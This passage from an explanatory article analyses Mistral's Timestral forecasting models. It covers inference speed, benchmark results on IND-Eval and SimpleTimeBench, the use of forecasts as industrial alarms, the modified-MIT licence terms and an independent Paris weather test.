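Latency only about doubles as the context grows from 128 to 2,048 steps, because fixed costs dominate. Beyond that, it grows almost in proportion to the context. At 32,768 steps, the largest model takes 1.3 seconds on eight threads. If throughput falls in the same proportion, the utility would need about 365 cores instead of 32.

Attention's quadratic scaling has a limited effect even at this length, because 32,768 steps are only 1,024 tokens. For each token in each block, attention over $M$ tokens takes about $4Md$ operations, while the main parameter matrices take about $26d^2$. With $M = 1{,}024$ and $d = 768$, attention takes only about a fifth as many operations as the matrices.

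A longer context isn't always worth the time. Pichler, Podest and colleagues (2026), in *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge*, tested other forecasting models on ten fev-bench tasks with very long series. Seven had been trained on contexts longer than 2,048 steps. Going from 2,048 steps to the trained limit raised TimesFM-2.5's skill score by 3.1 points but changed the other six models' scores by between −0.4 and +1.2. They did not test Timestral, and series with a yearly cycle may need the longer context. Still, an operator could start with 2,048 steps and check in a backtest whether more history helps.

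Adding series also increases the forecasting time, but by less than forecasting them separately would. Forecasting 32 related series together takes 7 to 15 times as long as forecasting one. Known-future covariates add more time than targets do. Forecasting one target with seven of these covariates takes 1.7 to 2.0 times as long as forecasting eight targets. Encoding the day of the week as seven flags would add this many covariates.

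Petralia and colleagues don't explain the extra overhead. Known-future covariates need extra tokens for the forecast horizon, but in a 96-step forecast, seven covariates add only 21 tokens to 536, or about 4%. The software may process these covariates separately because their attention mask differs from the targets'.

### The Pareto front compares size, not speed

The October scores support Mistral's claim that all four models were on the Pareto front of accuracy and size, but ci-proto has since taken over that position on fev-bench. Timestral-28M has lower errors than Chronos-2 on all six scores with less than a quarter of its parameters. The smallest model has almost the same GIFT-Eval MASE as the 200-million-parameter TimesFM-2.5 (0.7049 and 0.7050).

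A model with fewer parameters is a smaller download and needs less memory, so it can run on machines where a larger model can't. Pichler and colleagues couldn't run the largest Toto 2.0 on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, because its 9.4 gigabytes of parameters exceeded the available memory. Timestral-209M's parameters take up less than a tenth of that space.

But fewer parameters don't guarantee a faster forecast. Pichler and colleagues timed one forward pass with 2,048 steps of context on the Raspberry Pi and on two industrial controllers from Beckhoff, all without a GPU:

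| Model | Parameters (millions) | Raspberry Pi 5 | Beckhoff C6015 | Beckhoff C6025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toto 2.0 (22M) | 22 | 141 ms | 313 ms | 100 ms |
| Chronos-2-small | 28 | 831 ms | 403 ms | 96 ms |
| TiRex | 35 | 718 ms | 972 ms | 434 ms |
| TiRex-2 | 82.5 | 282 ms | 695 ms | 268 ms |
| Chronos-2 | 120 | 4,706 ms | 1,613 ms | 478 ms |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 200 | 1,440 ms | 2,830 ms | 886 ms |
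| Chronos-Bolt | 205 | 658 ms | 1,195 ms | 259 ms |

TiRex-2 is faster than TiRex on every device, although it has more than twice as many parameters. On the Raspberry Pi, Chronos-2 takes more than three times as long as the larger TimesFM-2.5, but on both Beckhoff controllers it is almost twice as fast. The order by speed therefore depends on the machine as well as the model. (Pichler and several colleagues work for NXAI, which develops TiRex, but the small Toto is faster than TiRex-2 on all three devices.)

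Petralia and colleagues did not time any competing models, so their results don't show whether Timestral is also on the front for speed. Running two passes puts it at a disadvantage, because Timestral-209M then does as much arithmetic as a similar model with about 419 million parameters does in a single pass. If TimesFM-3 needs only one pass, it could do less computation per forecast than Timestral-209M, even though it is larger, with 331 million parameters.

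*FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026), which compares forecasting methods on energy data, includes the test closest to Mistral's. On eight cores of an AMD Ryzen 9 9950X, Chronos-2 took a median of 1.4 seconds to forecast 96 steps from 2,000 steps of context, and TiRex-2 took 1.1 seconds.

These times are about ten times as long as Timestral-209M's 113 ms, but they include covariates. Interpolating between Mistral's figures for one series and for 32 suggests that Timestral-209M would take roughly 0.6 to 1.1 seconds with seven known-future covariates. That could make it somewhat faster than Chronos-2 and TiRex-2, but differences in processor, software and number of covariates could easily explain the gap.

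A fair test would run all the models on one machine, with the same inputs and each developer's recommended settings. The fev-bench leaderboard already records inference times, and Pichler and colleagues used them to identify the models with the best trade-offs between accuracy and speed, which were TiRex, TiRex-2, the 22M Toto 2.0 and Chronos-2.

### Choosing a size

For most users, the largest model is fast enough. At 3.5 series per second, one core can forecast 3,150 series every 15 minutes. The grid operator with a thousand substations needs only a third of a core, so a smaller model would save almost no compute.

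For 100,000 series, the 123M model is usually the better choice. It needs 13 fewer cores than the largest model and has only 0.2% more error on GIFT-Eval. Testing both makes sense for industrial data, because the largest model's lead in MASE grows to 2.6% on IND-Eval, a benchmark of data from physical systems. Switching from the 123M model to the 28M model saves another 14 cores but raises the GIFT-Eval error by 2.9%, so it makes sense mainly when cores are scarce.

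The two smallest models suit cheap hardware installed beside a machine. Nobody has published timings for Timestral on such devices, but the 28M model is similar in size to the 22M Toto and uses the same patch length. Timestral-28M might take 0.3 to 0.4 seconds on a Raspberry Pi, allowing for two passes. Timestral-209M would probably need a few seconds, which is fast enough for a forecast every 15 minutes.

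If processing time is limited, giving the model more data may help more than using a larger model. The smallest Timestral takes about as long with 32,768 steps of context as the largest does with 2,048. For a series with a strong yearly cycle, the small model with the long context could well be more accurate. Adding useful covariates, which clearly helped Chronos-2 on fev-bench, can also lower the error by more than switching from the smallest Timestral to the largest.

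Users can backtest the models on their own series to see whether a larger one helps. In slabb's test on Paris weather, the smallest Timestral matched the largest.

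## Industrial use and licence terms

Mistral's main example of where Timestral could be used is an industrial plant, whose data look quite different from most of GIFT-Eval. A plant records readings from many linked sensors every few seconds, and its staff often need forecasts for the next hour rather than the next week. Haugland, Gulin and colleagues at Cognite, which sells software for industrial data, introduced a public benchmark for such data in *IND-Eval* (2026).

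### What IND-Eval tests

IND-Eval has 187 tasks from nine public datasets in energy, manufacturing and transport. GIFT-Eval also contains three of these datasets. In the other six, forecast horizons run from five minutes to about two days, whereas most of GIFT-Eval's are longer than a day. On average, 75% of a dataset's tasks have several targets, compared with 21% in GIFT-Eval.

Models receive at most 4,096 steps of context, which is 2.3 hours when a sensor reports every two seconds. Industrial machines rarely follow a fixed cycle over such short periods, so in most tasks the seasonal naive forecast repeats the last reading. The scores below are MASE relative to that baseline, so lower is better.

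| Dataset | What it records | Sampling interval | Tasks | Chronos-2 | TiRex-2 | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3W | oil wells | 1–2 s | 20 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.756 |
| NEATS | offshore drilling | 1–12 s | 42 | 0.915 | 0.899 | 0.924 |
| PRONTO | mixed flows in pipes | 2 s | 12 | 0.754 | 0.957 | 0.617 |
| Mesa del Sol | a microgrid | 10 s–5 min | 3 | 0.864 | 0.901 | 0.841 |
| Tablet compression | drug manufacturing | 10 s | 75 | 0.744 | 0.736 | 0.729 |
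| MetroPT-3 | a metro train's air supply | 10 s | 3 | 0.409 | 0.394 | 0.354 |
| ETT | electricity transformers | 15 min–1 week | 16 | 0.853 | 0.856 | 0.836 |
| Electricity | 370 customers' meters | 15 min–1 week | 8 | 0.680 | 0.723 | 0.699 |
| Solar | 137 simulated solar plants | 10 min–1 week | 8 | 0.891 | 0.911 | 0.869 |
| All nine | | | 187 | 0.755 | 0.779 | 0.713 |

TimesFM-3 came first overall and on seven of the nine datasets, but TiRex-2 was best on offshore drilling and Chronos-2 on electricity meters. Scores differed more between datasets (0.18 on average) than between models on the same dataset (0.05). All three models had about 60% less error than the baseline on the metro train, but no more than 10% less on offshore drilling. Haugland and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a model on data that represent the intended use.

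They did not test classical methods beyond the naive forecasts, so the results don't show whether an ARIMA model fitted to a single well would do better. They also did not check the task definitions with people who run such equipment.

### Mistral's run

Petralia and colleagues ran the four Timestral models and eleven competitors on IND-Eval themselves, with the official data windows and the same limit of 4,096 steps. That is an eighth of the longest context Timestral can use. The competitors were the three models above, t0-gamma, t0-beta, all five sizes of Toto 2.0 and a model called Granite-PatchTST-FM-r2. The top four were:

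| Model | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Timestral-209M | 0.646 | 0.435 |
| Timestral-123M | 0.663 | 0.441 |
| Timestral-28M | 0.692 | 0.464 |
| t0-gamma | 0.697 | 0.469 |

Timestral-209M's error is about 7% lower than t0-gamma's on both scores, compared with a gap of 0.5% to 2.4% between the two models on the three general benchmarks. Timestral-28M, which has about a ninth of t0-gamma's parameters, also beats it on both scores, although it trails t0-gamma on all six general scores.

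### Why the lead is wider

Some of the difference could be chance. IND-Eval gives each of its nine datasets equal weight, so the aggregate depends on far fewer independent results than 187. The scores of TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2 give an idea of how much this matters. The logarithm of their MASE ratio varies between datasets with a standard deviation of about 0.077. If Timestral-209M and t0-gamma differ as unevenly, the 95% margin of error on their gap is roughly

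$$2.3 \times \frac{0.077}{\sqrt{9}} \approx 0.06,$$

or about six percentage points. (The factor is 2.3 instead of the usual 1.96 because there are only nine datasets.) Timestral would still be ahead, but its true lead on data of this kind could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. The lower end is no larger than its lead on TIME or fev-bench.

A single dataset can also have a large effect on the aggregate score. On the Mesa del Sol microgrid, which has only three tasks, TimesFM-3's relative CRPS is 0.481 and Chronos-2's is 0.948. That dataset alone lowers TimesFM-3's aggregate by 7% relative to Chronos-2's, as much as Timestral's lead over t0-gamma. Petralia and colleagues publish no scores for individual datasets. They report that Timestral-209M beat each competitor they selected on a majority of the 187 tasks, although tablet compression and offshore drilling account for 117 of them.

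If the wider lead is real, nobody has shown what causes it. The training data seem at least as likely an explanation as attention across linked sensors. In an experiment, Haugland and colleagues found that changing only the synthetic data can shift industrial accuracy by an amount similar to the lead. TimesFM-3 also forecasts several series jointly, and joint forecasting of targets barely helped Chronos-2 on fev-bench.

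They looked at two faults in the oil-well data: severe slugging, in which liquid and gas arrive in alternating surges, and flow instability. The sensor readings oscillate smoothly, while series from the general simulator SarSim0 are much rougher. Haugland and colleagues therefore used SarSim0's series as forces that shake a random network of masses and springs, and recorded the movement of a few masses as if they were sensors. The network follows

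$$\ddot{r} + (\alpha I + \beta K)\,\dot{r} + K r = S f,$$

where $r$ contains the positions of the masses relative to rest and $f$ the forces. $K$ describes the stiffness of the springs, $S$ determines which masses the forces act on, and the middle term damps the motion. They then trained the same small model on three kinds of synthetic data. These are its MASE scores relative to seasonal naive:

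| Training data | Slugging | Flow instability | 54 single-series GIFT-Eval tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SarSim0 | 0.703 | 0.714 | 0.794 |
| Spring networks | 0.668 | 0.698 | 1.137 |
| Half of each | 0.639 | 0.677 | 0.826 |

The mixture lowered the error by 9% on slugging and 5% on flow instability, and raised it by 4% on GIFT-Eval. The results come from one training run per recipe, and Haugland and colleagues chose the two faults after seeing preliminary scores. Mistral's generators might produce more signals of this kind than its rivals' generators, but Mistral hasn't published their formulas.

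Overlap with training data is also possible, because the oil-well data have been public since 2019. Haugland and colleagues found no documented overlap between the six industrial datasets and the training data of the three models they tested, though none of the developers fully discloses its training data. Mistral has not named the real data used to train Timestral, so the same check isn't possible. Mistral could narrow down the explanations by publishing scores for each dataset and rerunning the models with every sensor forecast separately.

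### From a forecast to an alarm

Mistral's announcement describes how a plant with thousands of sensors could use the model:

1. Timestral runs continuously on the sensor data and detects anomalies.
2. When it flags one on a pump, an AI agent looks for similar failures in past sensor data.
3. The agent starts further agents to investigate the cause, using maintenance records, shift logs, equipment manuals and readings from related machines.
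4. It drafts a diagnosis with the evidence and possible next steps.

The announcement doesn't explain how step 1 turns a forecast into an alarm. The simplest rule would be to flag any reading outside the range between the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles, the most extreme that Timestral predicts. If the quantiles are accurate, 2% of normal readings fall outside that range. A healthy plant with 5,000 sensors that each report once a minute would produce 7.2 million readings a day, and 144,000 of them would be false alarms.

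Requiring three unusual readings in a row would reduce the false alarms to about 58 a day if the readings were independent. There would be more than that, because a reading that is unusually high one minute tends to be high the next. Each false alarm would try the staff's patience and also add to the system's cost, because it would start a team of agents.

Known-future covariates can prevent some false alarms. If the model receives the production schedule, a planned increase in load should already be in the forecast.

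Slow faults pose the opposite problem. Suppose a bearing warms by 0.1 degrees an hour. A forecast for the next minute is based on recent readings, so it already includes most of the drift, and each new reading looks normal. The plant would do better to forecast several days ahead and raise an alarm when, say, the 0.9 quantile passes the bearing's safe limit. If the bearing is at 75 degrees and the limit is 80, a median forecast that continues the trend should reach the limit 50 hours ahead.

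### Finding similar failures

Step 2 relies on embeddings, vectors that summarise a stretch of data so that a computer can search for similar stretches. Timestral's context tokens could work as embeddings, since each already summarises 32 readings. The agent would compare the faulty pump's tokens with those stored from earlier failures and retrieve the closest matches.

However, the technical report gives no results for anomaly detection, and Petralia and colleagues describe using embeddings for it as "a further direction". Training shapes the representations of context tokens only to improve the forecast, so two failures with the same cause will have similar embeddings only if similar representations help predict what comes next.

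Timestral's input scaling also limits what such embeddings can contain. A bearing that warms from 40 to 50 degrees and one that warms from 80 to 90 in the same pattern have identical inputs after rescaling, so their embeddings would be identical too. This could help an engineer find the same fault on a different type of pump. But it hides that one bearing is dangerously hot, so the search would also need the original temperatures.

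IND-Eval measures forecast error, not how many faults a system detects, so good scores can't show that the monitoring would work. Its metro-train tasks leave out the four periods with reported air leaks. The oil-well data would suit a test better because they come with labels for nine kinds of undesirable event. Researchers could measure how many events an alarm based on Timestral catches, how early it catches them, and how many false alarms it raises. Steps 3 and 4 need a separate test on cases where engineers know the cause. Mistral presents the whole system as something a plant could build and reports no results from a customer.

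### Fine-tuning and the Forged models

Companies can fine-tune Timestral on their own data through Mistral Forge, Mistral's service for customising models. If the licence allows, a company could also fine-tune the downloaded parameters itself, but it would need its own training code because Mistral released only the code for making forecasts. Mistral has published no accuracy figures for fine-tuned versions, and all the scores above are for the released models.

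In the spring-network experiment, the model trained only on spring networks did worse than seasonal naive on the general tasks, while the model trained on the mixture kept most of its general accuracy and also did best on the two faults. Both models were trained from scratch, so fine-tuning may behave differently. Still, a company that fine-tunes on one pump should test the model on its other machines before using it there.

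Mistral plans to offer the same service for Crashtral, the crash model that joined Timestral in the Forged line in December 2026. Crashtral's weights are due in January 2027.

### Who can use the weights

Timestral has a modified MIT licence, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral AI lance Timestral, une famille de modèles de prévision* (2026), an automated summary of an article from the news site MarkTechPost. The standard MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell a work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Mistral has used the name "modified MIT" before, but the name doesn't specify what was changed.

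Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covers its coding model Devstral 2, grants no rights to companies whose worldwide revenue, including that of subsidiaries, exceeded $20 million in the preceding month. These companies can ask Mistral for a commercial licence, which it may refuse, or use the model on Mistral's servers. The software developer Simon Willison called this licence "janky". Mistral also released its general-purpose model Medium 3.5 under a modified MIT licence in April 2026.

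If Timestral has the same terms, they would exclude many of the companies in Mistral's example. The revenue limit is equivalent to $240 million a year, and a plant with thousands of sensors often belongs to a group with more revenue than that. A utility whose customers each pay $100 a month could use the weights for free if it had 100,000 customers and so $10 million in monthly revenue, but not if it had 250,000 customers and $25 million.

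The wording has some less obvious consequences:

- The limit applies to any use, so a large company would need permission even for an internal trial.
- It also applies to a person whose employer exceeds the limit, apparently even for a private project.
- Because it looks only at the preceding month, a retailer that earns $15 million in most months and $25 million in December would lose its rights in January and regain them in February.
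- Modified versions have the same limit. A small consultancy could fine-tune the model, but a large manufacturer couldn't run the result without a commercial licence.

The text doesn't mention forecasts, so a lawyer would need to say whether the consultancy could run the model itself and sell the manufacturer only the forecasts. Companies near or above the limit should check the licence file that comes with Timestral's weights, since its terms may differ from Devstral 2's.

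Le Fil IA reports that TimesFM-3 has a non-commercial licence, while Chronos-2 and Toto 2.0 use Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that allows commercial use by companies of any size. In *TimesFM 2.5 200M CoreAI*, the developer mlboydaisuke lists Google's previous version, TimesFM 2.5, under Apache 2.0 as well.

These terms can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. A large manufacturer can't use TimesFM-3 commercially under its public licence, so it may have to choose between paying for Timestral and using Chronos-2 or Toto for free. On IND-Eval, Timestral-209M's MASE is about 14% lower than Haugland and colleagues measured for Chronos-2. The manufacturer could first run Chronos-2 on its own sensor data and ask Mistral for a trial of Timestral to see whether the improvement is worth the price.

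## Tests outside the leaderboards: Paris weather and simple patterns

On 20 October 2026, five days after Timestral's release, the developer Sam Labbe, who writes as slabb, published a test of three Timestral sizes. He compared them with baseline forecasting rules that each fit in a single line of code, using a series from a known generator and recent weather in Paris. With one summer of weather as context, Timestral-209M did worse than a rule that repeats yesterday's values. With three years of weather, it beat every baseline by about a third, and the smallest model did as well as the largest.

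slabb's summary gives these outcomes without the weather variable, the forecast horizon, the error measure or the number of forecasts. It also leaves open whether the readings were hourly or daily.

Other foundation models have lost to rules this simple. In *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data*, Toner, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested several, including Chronos and TimesFM, on demand data from Huawei's data centres. Seasonal naive forecasting beat all of them on every dataset and every horizon. Mistral's team probably knew this result, because Artjom Joosen, who co-wrote the paper, appears to be a core contributor to Timestral.

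### Why three years could help so much

The length of the context depends on the sampling interval, but both contexts fit within Timestral's limit of 32,768 steps either way:

| Context | Hourly steps | Patches | Daily steps | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One summer (92 days) | 2,208 | 69 | 92 | 3 |
| Three years (1,096 days) | 26,304 | 822 | 1,096 | 35 |

One summer of readings doesn't cover a full yearly cycle. Timestral also receives no dates, so nothing in the input indicates that the readings come from a summer or that colder months follow.

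Suppose the variable was temperature and the forecasts were for early October, when the normal temperature is 14 degrees. The summer average was 21. Actual temperatures differ from the normal by typically 3 degrees, and 70% of any difference carries over to the next day. If $n$ is the normal and $y_T$ is today's temperature, the best forecast for $h$ days ahead is

$$\hat y_{T+h} = n + 0.7^h\,(y_T - n).$$

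A model that has only the summer to go by might use 21 for $n$. Its forecast for tomorrow would then be 2.1 degrees too warm on average. These are the typical errors in degrees (the root of the mean squared error), ignoring the small change in the normal over a week:

| Forecast | 1 day ahead | 7 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the latest value | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Formula with the summer average | 3.0 | 7.1 |
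| Formula with the correct normal | 2.1 | 3.0 |

The order matches slabb's results. The more elaborate forecast does worse than simple repetition when it uses the wrong seasonal average, but with the right one it beats repetition by 8% a day ahead and 26% a week ahead. In this example the advantage can't exceed 29% at any forecast length, so a lead of a third could come largely from having the right seasonal average.

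The choice of baselines therefore matters. Averaging the same dates in earlier years also takes only a line of code, and it would get most of this benefit without a neural network. If slabb included such a baseline and Timestral still beat it by a third, the result is much more impressive than beating "repeat yesterday".

In hourly data, Timestral can compare a patch quite directly with one from the previous year. The patch 273 places back is 8,736 hours earlier, or exactly 364 days, so it covers the same hours of the day. Timestral most likely learned to use cycles this long during post-training, when the sequences were long enough to contain them.

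If the context was the summer of 2026, it was also an unusually poor guide to normal weather. According to Meteored's *« C’est du jamais-vu dans l’histoire »* (2026), Paris was due to pass 25 °C for the 100th time that year on 15 September, which had never happened before. A model given only those months would have no data from a cooler summer in its context.

Short histories are a problem for classical methods too. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares TimesFM-3 with classical models on simulated series. Automatic ARIMA and ETS (a family of exponential smoothing models) had their largest failures when the history had only two seasonal cycles, too few to fit a seasonal formula.

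But a full year of context isn't always necessary. In Nicolaysen's test, Timestral beat both fitted methods in 2025 with only 341 days of hourly data. Several years of context presumably help most when the yearly cycle is strong, as it is for Paris temperatures.

A user with three years of hourly readings could first try daily averages if a daily forecast is enough. They cover the same yearly cycle in 1,096 steps instead of 26,304, for which the largest model takes about a second on eight threads. A user with only one summer of readings could add the official normal temperature for each date as a known-future covariate. The model would then only have to learn that temperatures stay close to the normal, and one summer may well be enough data for that.

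### How much the Paris test can settle

slabb's title concludes that "the model was not the variable", meaning that the amount of context mattered more than the choice of model. The results support this for the sizes of Timestral in the test. The summary mentions no rival foundation model, so the test has no bearing on whether Timestral deserves its place above t0-gamma or TimesFM-3.

The tie between the smallest and largest models is weak evidence that they are equally accurate. Their errors differ by 7% on GIFT-Eval, and a gap of that size could easily disappear in a small sample of weather from one city. Errors on neighbouring days also tend to be similar, because one warm spell can spoil a week of forecasts.

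In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, the statistician Rob Hyndman recommends first checking that the statistical baselines are well implemented, since papers often compare foundation models with poorly tuned versions of classical methods. He also recommends backtesting on one's own data from many successive dates. slabb's use of fresh data broadly fits this advice, but one-line baselines are easy to beat, and an ARIMA model with a yearly term would have been a harder test.

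Fresh data are valuable for testing because developers can't have trained on them. *Foundation or Formula?* cites a 2025 count by Meyer and colleagues, who examined 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 foundation models. Only about 6% had never been in any model's training data. Mistral hasn't named its real training data, so weather from after Timestral's release is a safer test than any public archive.

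A known generator has a different advantage, because it shows how good a forecast could be. If the generator adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to a fixed cycle, no forecaster can have an average miss below about 1.6 in the long run. A model with an average miss of 1.7 could barely improve. slabb's summary gives no separate figures for this part of the test.

A good result on generated data should also be interpreted with some caution, because Timestral was pretrained entirely on generated data. The model wouldn't have seen the exact series, but it might have seen others produced by the same type of formula. *Foundation or Formula?* raises the same problem for its own simulations, because synthetic training data contain seasonal patterns, level shifts and sparse spikes much like those in the test. It concludes that the effect of this similarity can't be measured and might go in either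 direction.

### Twenty-eight simple patterns

SimpleTimeBench tests models on series so simple that the ideal forecast is known. Stein and four colleagues at Layer 6 AI built it and used it to test Chronos-2 and what appear to be the first versions of Moirai and Toto. They presented it at the ICML conference before Timestral came out, and they did not test Timestral.

| Type of series | Processes | Examples | Ideal forecast |
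|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trends | 4 | straight line, exponential growth | exact continuation |
| Regular cycles | 6 | sine wave, square wave | exact continuation |
| Changing cycles | 3 | fading or growing wave | exact continuation |
| Independent noise | 9 | normal, Poisson | a constant with the right range |
| Correlated random series | 6 | random walk, sudden impulses | for a random walk, the latest value with a widening range |

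Each process supplies 1,024 series. A model receives 208 steps and forecasts the next 48. In hourly data, 208 steps would cover less than nine days. Stein's team left the effect of longer contexts for future work.

On trends and cycles, all three models tended to forecast too close to the series's past average. If the average is 50 and the true value is 100, a forecast of 80 errs towards the average and one of 110 errs away from it. An unbiased model should make each kind of error about half the time. Chronos-2 erred towards the average in 69% of cases, Toto in 66% and Moirai in 80%. The forecasts also moved only about half as much from one step to the next as the true values did. However, the percentages count tiny errors the same as large ones, and Chronos-2 forecast straight lines very well.

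Exponential growth was harder to forecast. A quantity that grows by 2% per step is 2.6 times as large after 48 steps, but the models' forecasts rose too slowly. Slower forecasts may be reasonable outside the test, since real growth usually levels off at some point and a model trained on realistic series should allow for that.

*Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports the opposite error. The two models it examines overestimated persistence, the tendency of a series to stay where it is, when the true persistence was low. Both errors could be explained by the models pulling unusual series towards what was typical in training. The paper suggests a similar cause, since the training data it covers lean heavily towards cyclical series.

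A user who has good reason to expect exponential growth to continue can take the logarithm of each reading before running the model, which turns the growth into a straight line. The predicted quantiles stay valid when converted back, as they do with asinh.

Stein's team also tried to fix Chronos-2 by fine-tuning it. Training on exponential series alone cut the percentage error on them by more than half, so the input scaling doesn't prevent the model from learning such growth. This is encouraging for Timestral, whose scaling also ends with an asinh step. Training on all 28 processes at once helped much less, with a median improvement of 4.6% in percentage error. The team suspects a limit in the architecture, but it used only one training setup and acknowledges that another might work better.

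### Leading indicators

In another part of SimpleTimeBench, the model receives a past-only covariate that is a copy of the target, shifted 48 steps earlier. The last 48 values of the covariate are therefore the values to forecast, so a model that detected the shift could forecast without error by copying them.

Chronos-2 hardly used the leading indicators. On random walks, the ratio of its error to that of repeating the latest value was 1.02 without the indicator and 0.98 with it. Fine-tuning on series with leading indicators lowered the ratio to 0.77, which is still far from zero, so the network can learn to use some of the information.

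The results for Moirai and Toto are harder to interpret. Moirai's ratio on random walks rose from 1.07 to 5.06 with the perfect indicator, and to 4.75 with an unrelated second series. Moirai and Toto also have identical errors, to two decimals, on one type of series whenever a covariate is present. Two different models are unlikely to match this closely, so the test may have mishandled the extra series.

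For a more realistic test, Stein's team used hourly water flow at two places on the Delaware River about 100 miles apart. Changes upstream reach the downstream gauge roughly 14 hours later, and the models forecast 14 hours ahead. The team also constructed an artificial case in which the covariate gave Nvidia's share price 16 days early. It compared Chronos-2 with DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters that it trained on each dataset in a few minutes. The scores are MASE:

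| Model | River, no covariate | River, with covariate | Nvidia, no covariate | Nvidia, with covariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 7.16 | 6.74 | 10.56 | 9.90 |
| DLinear | 8.82 | 6.69 | 11.29 | 4.29 |

DLinear gained far more from the covariate in both cases. On the river, this only made it about as accurate as Chronos-2, which had started from a better forecast. DLinear's squared error was 25% lower, but its percentage error was slightly higher. The Nvidia result is much clearer, but no real investor has such an indicator.

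Chronos-2 also has trouble with simple covariates in other experiments. *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS* (Berthelier, Baranova et al.) found that TabPFN-TS, which adapts a model for tables to forecasting, captured simple relationships better than Chronos-2, especially at short horizons. Adrien Petralia, one of the paper's co-authors, appears to be a core contributor to Timestral, so Timestral's designers probably knew about this weakness, but they report no test of whether they fixed it.

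Timestral's network can pass information from a leading indicator to another series, through attention over time and then attention across series. It is not known whether the model learned to do this in training. SimpleTimeBench is public and uses GIFT-Eval's data format, so anyone could test this by running Timestral on it.

Until then, a user who knows the delay can do this step by hand. Shifting the upstream readings 14 hours later lines them up with the downstream flow they predict. The shifted series then extends 14 hours into the future and can enter the model as a known-future covariate. Stein's team showed that Chronos-2 can use such input. When a known-future covariate contained the target's actual future values, the model reproduced them almost perfectly. On a real river the delay varies with the flow, so the shifted readings would match less closely, and they would cover only the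 first 14 hours of a forecast.
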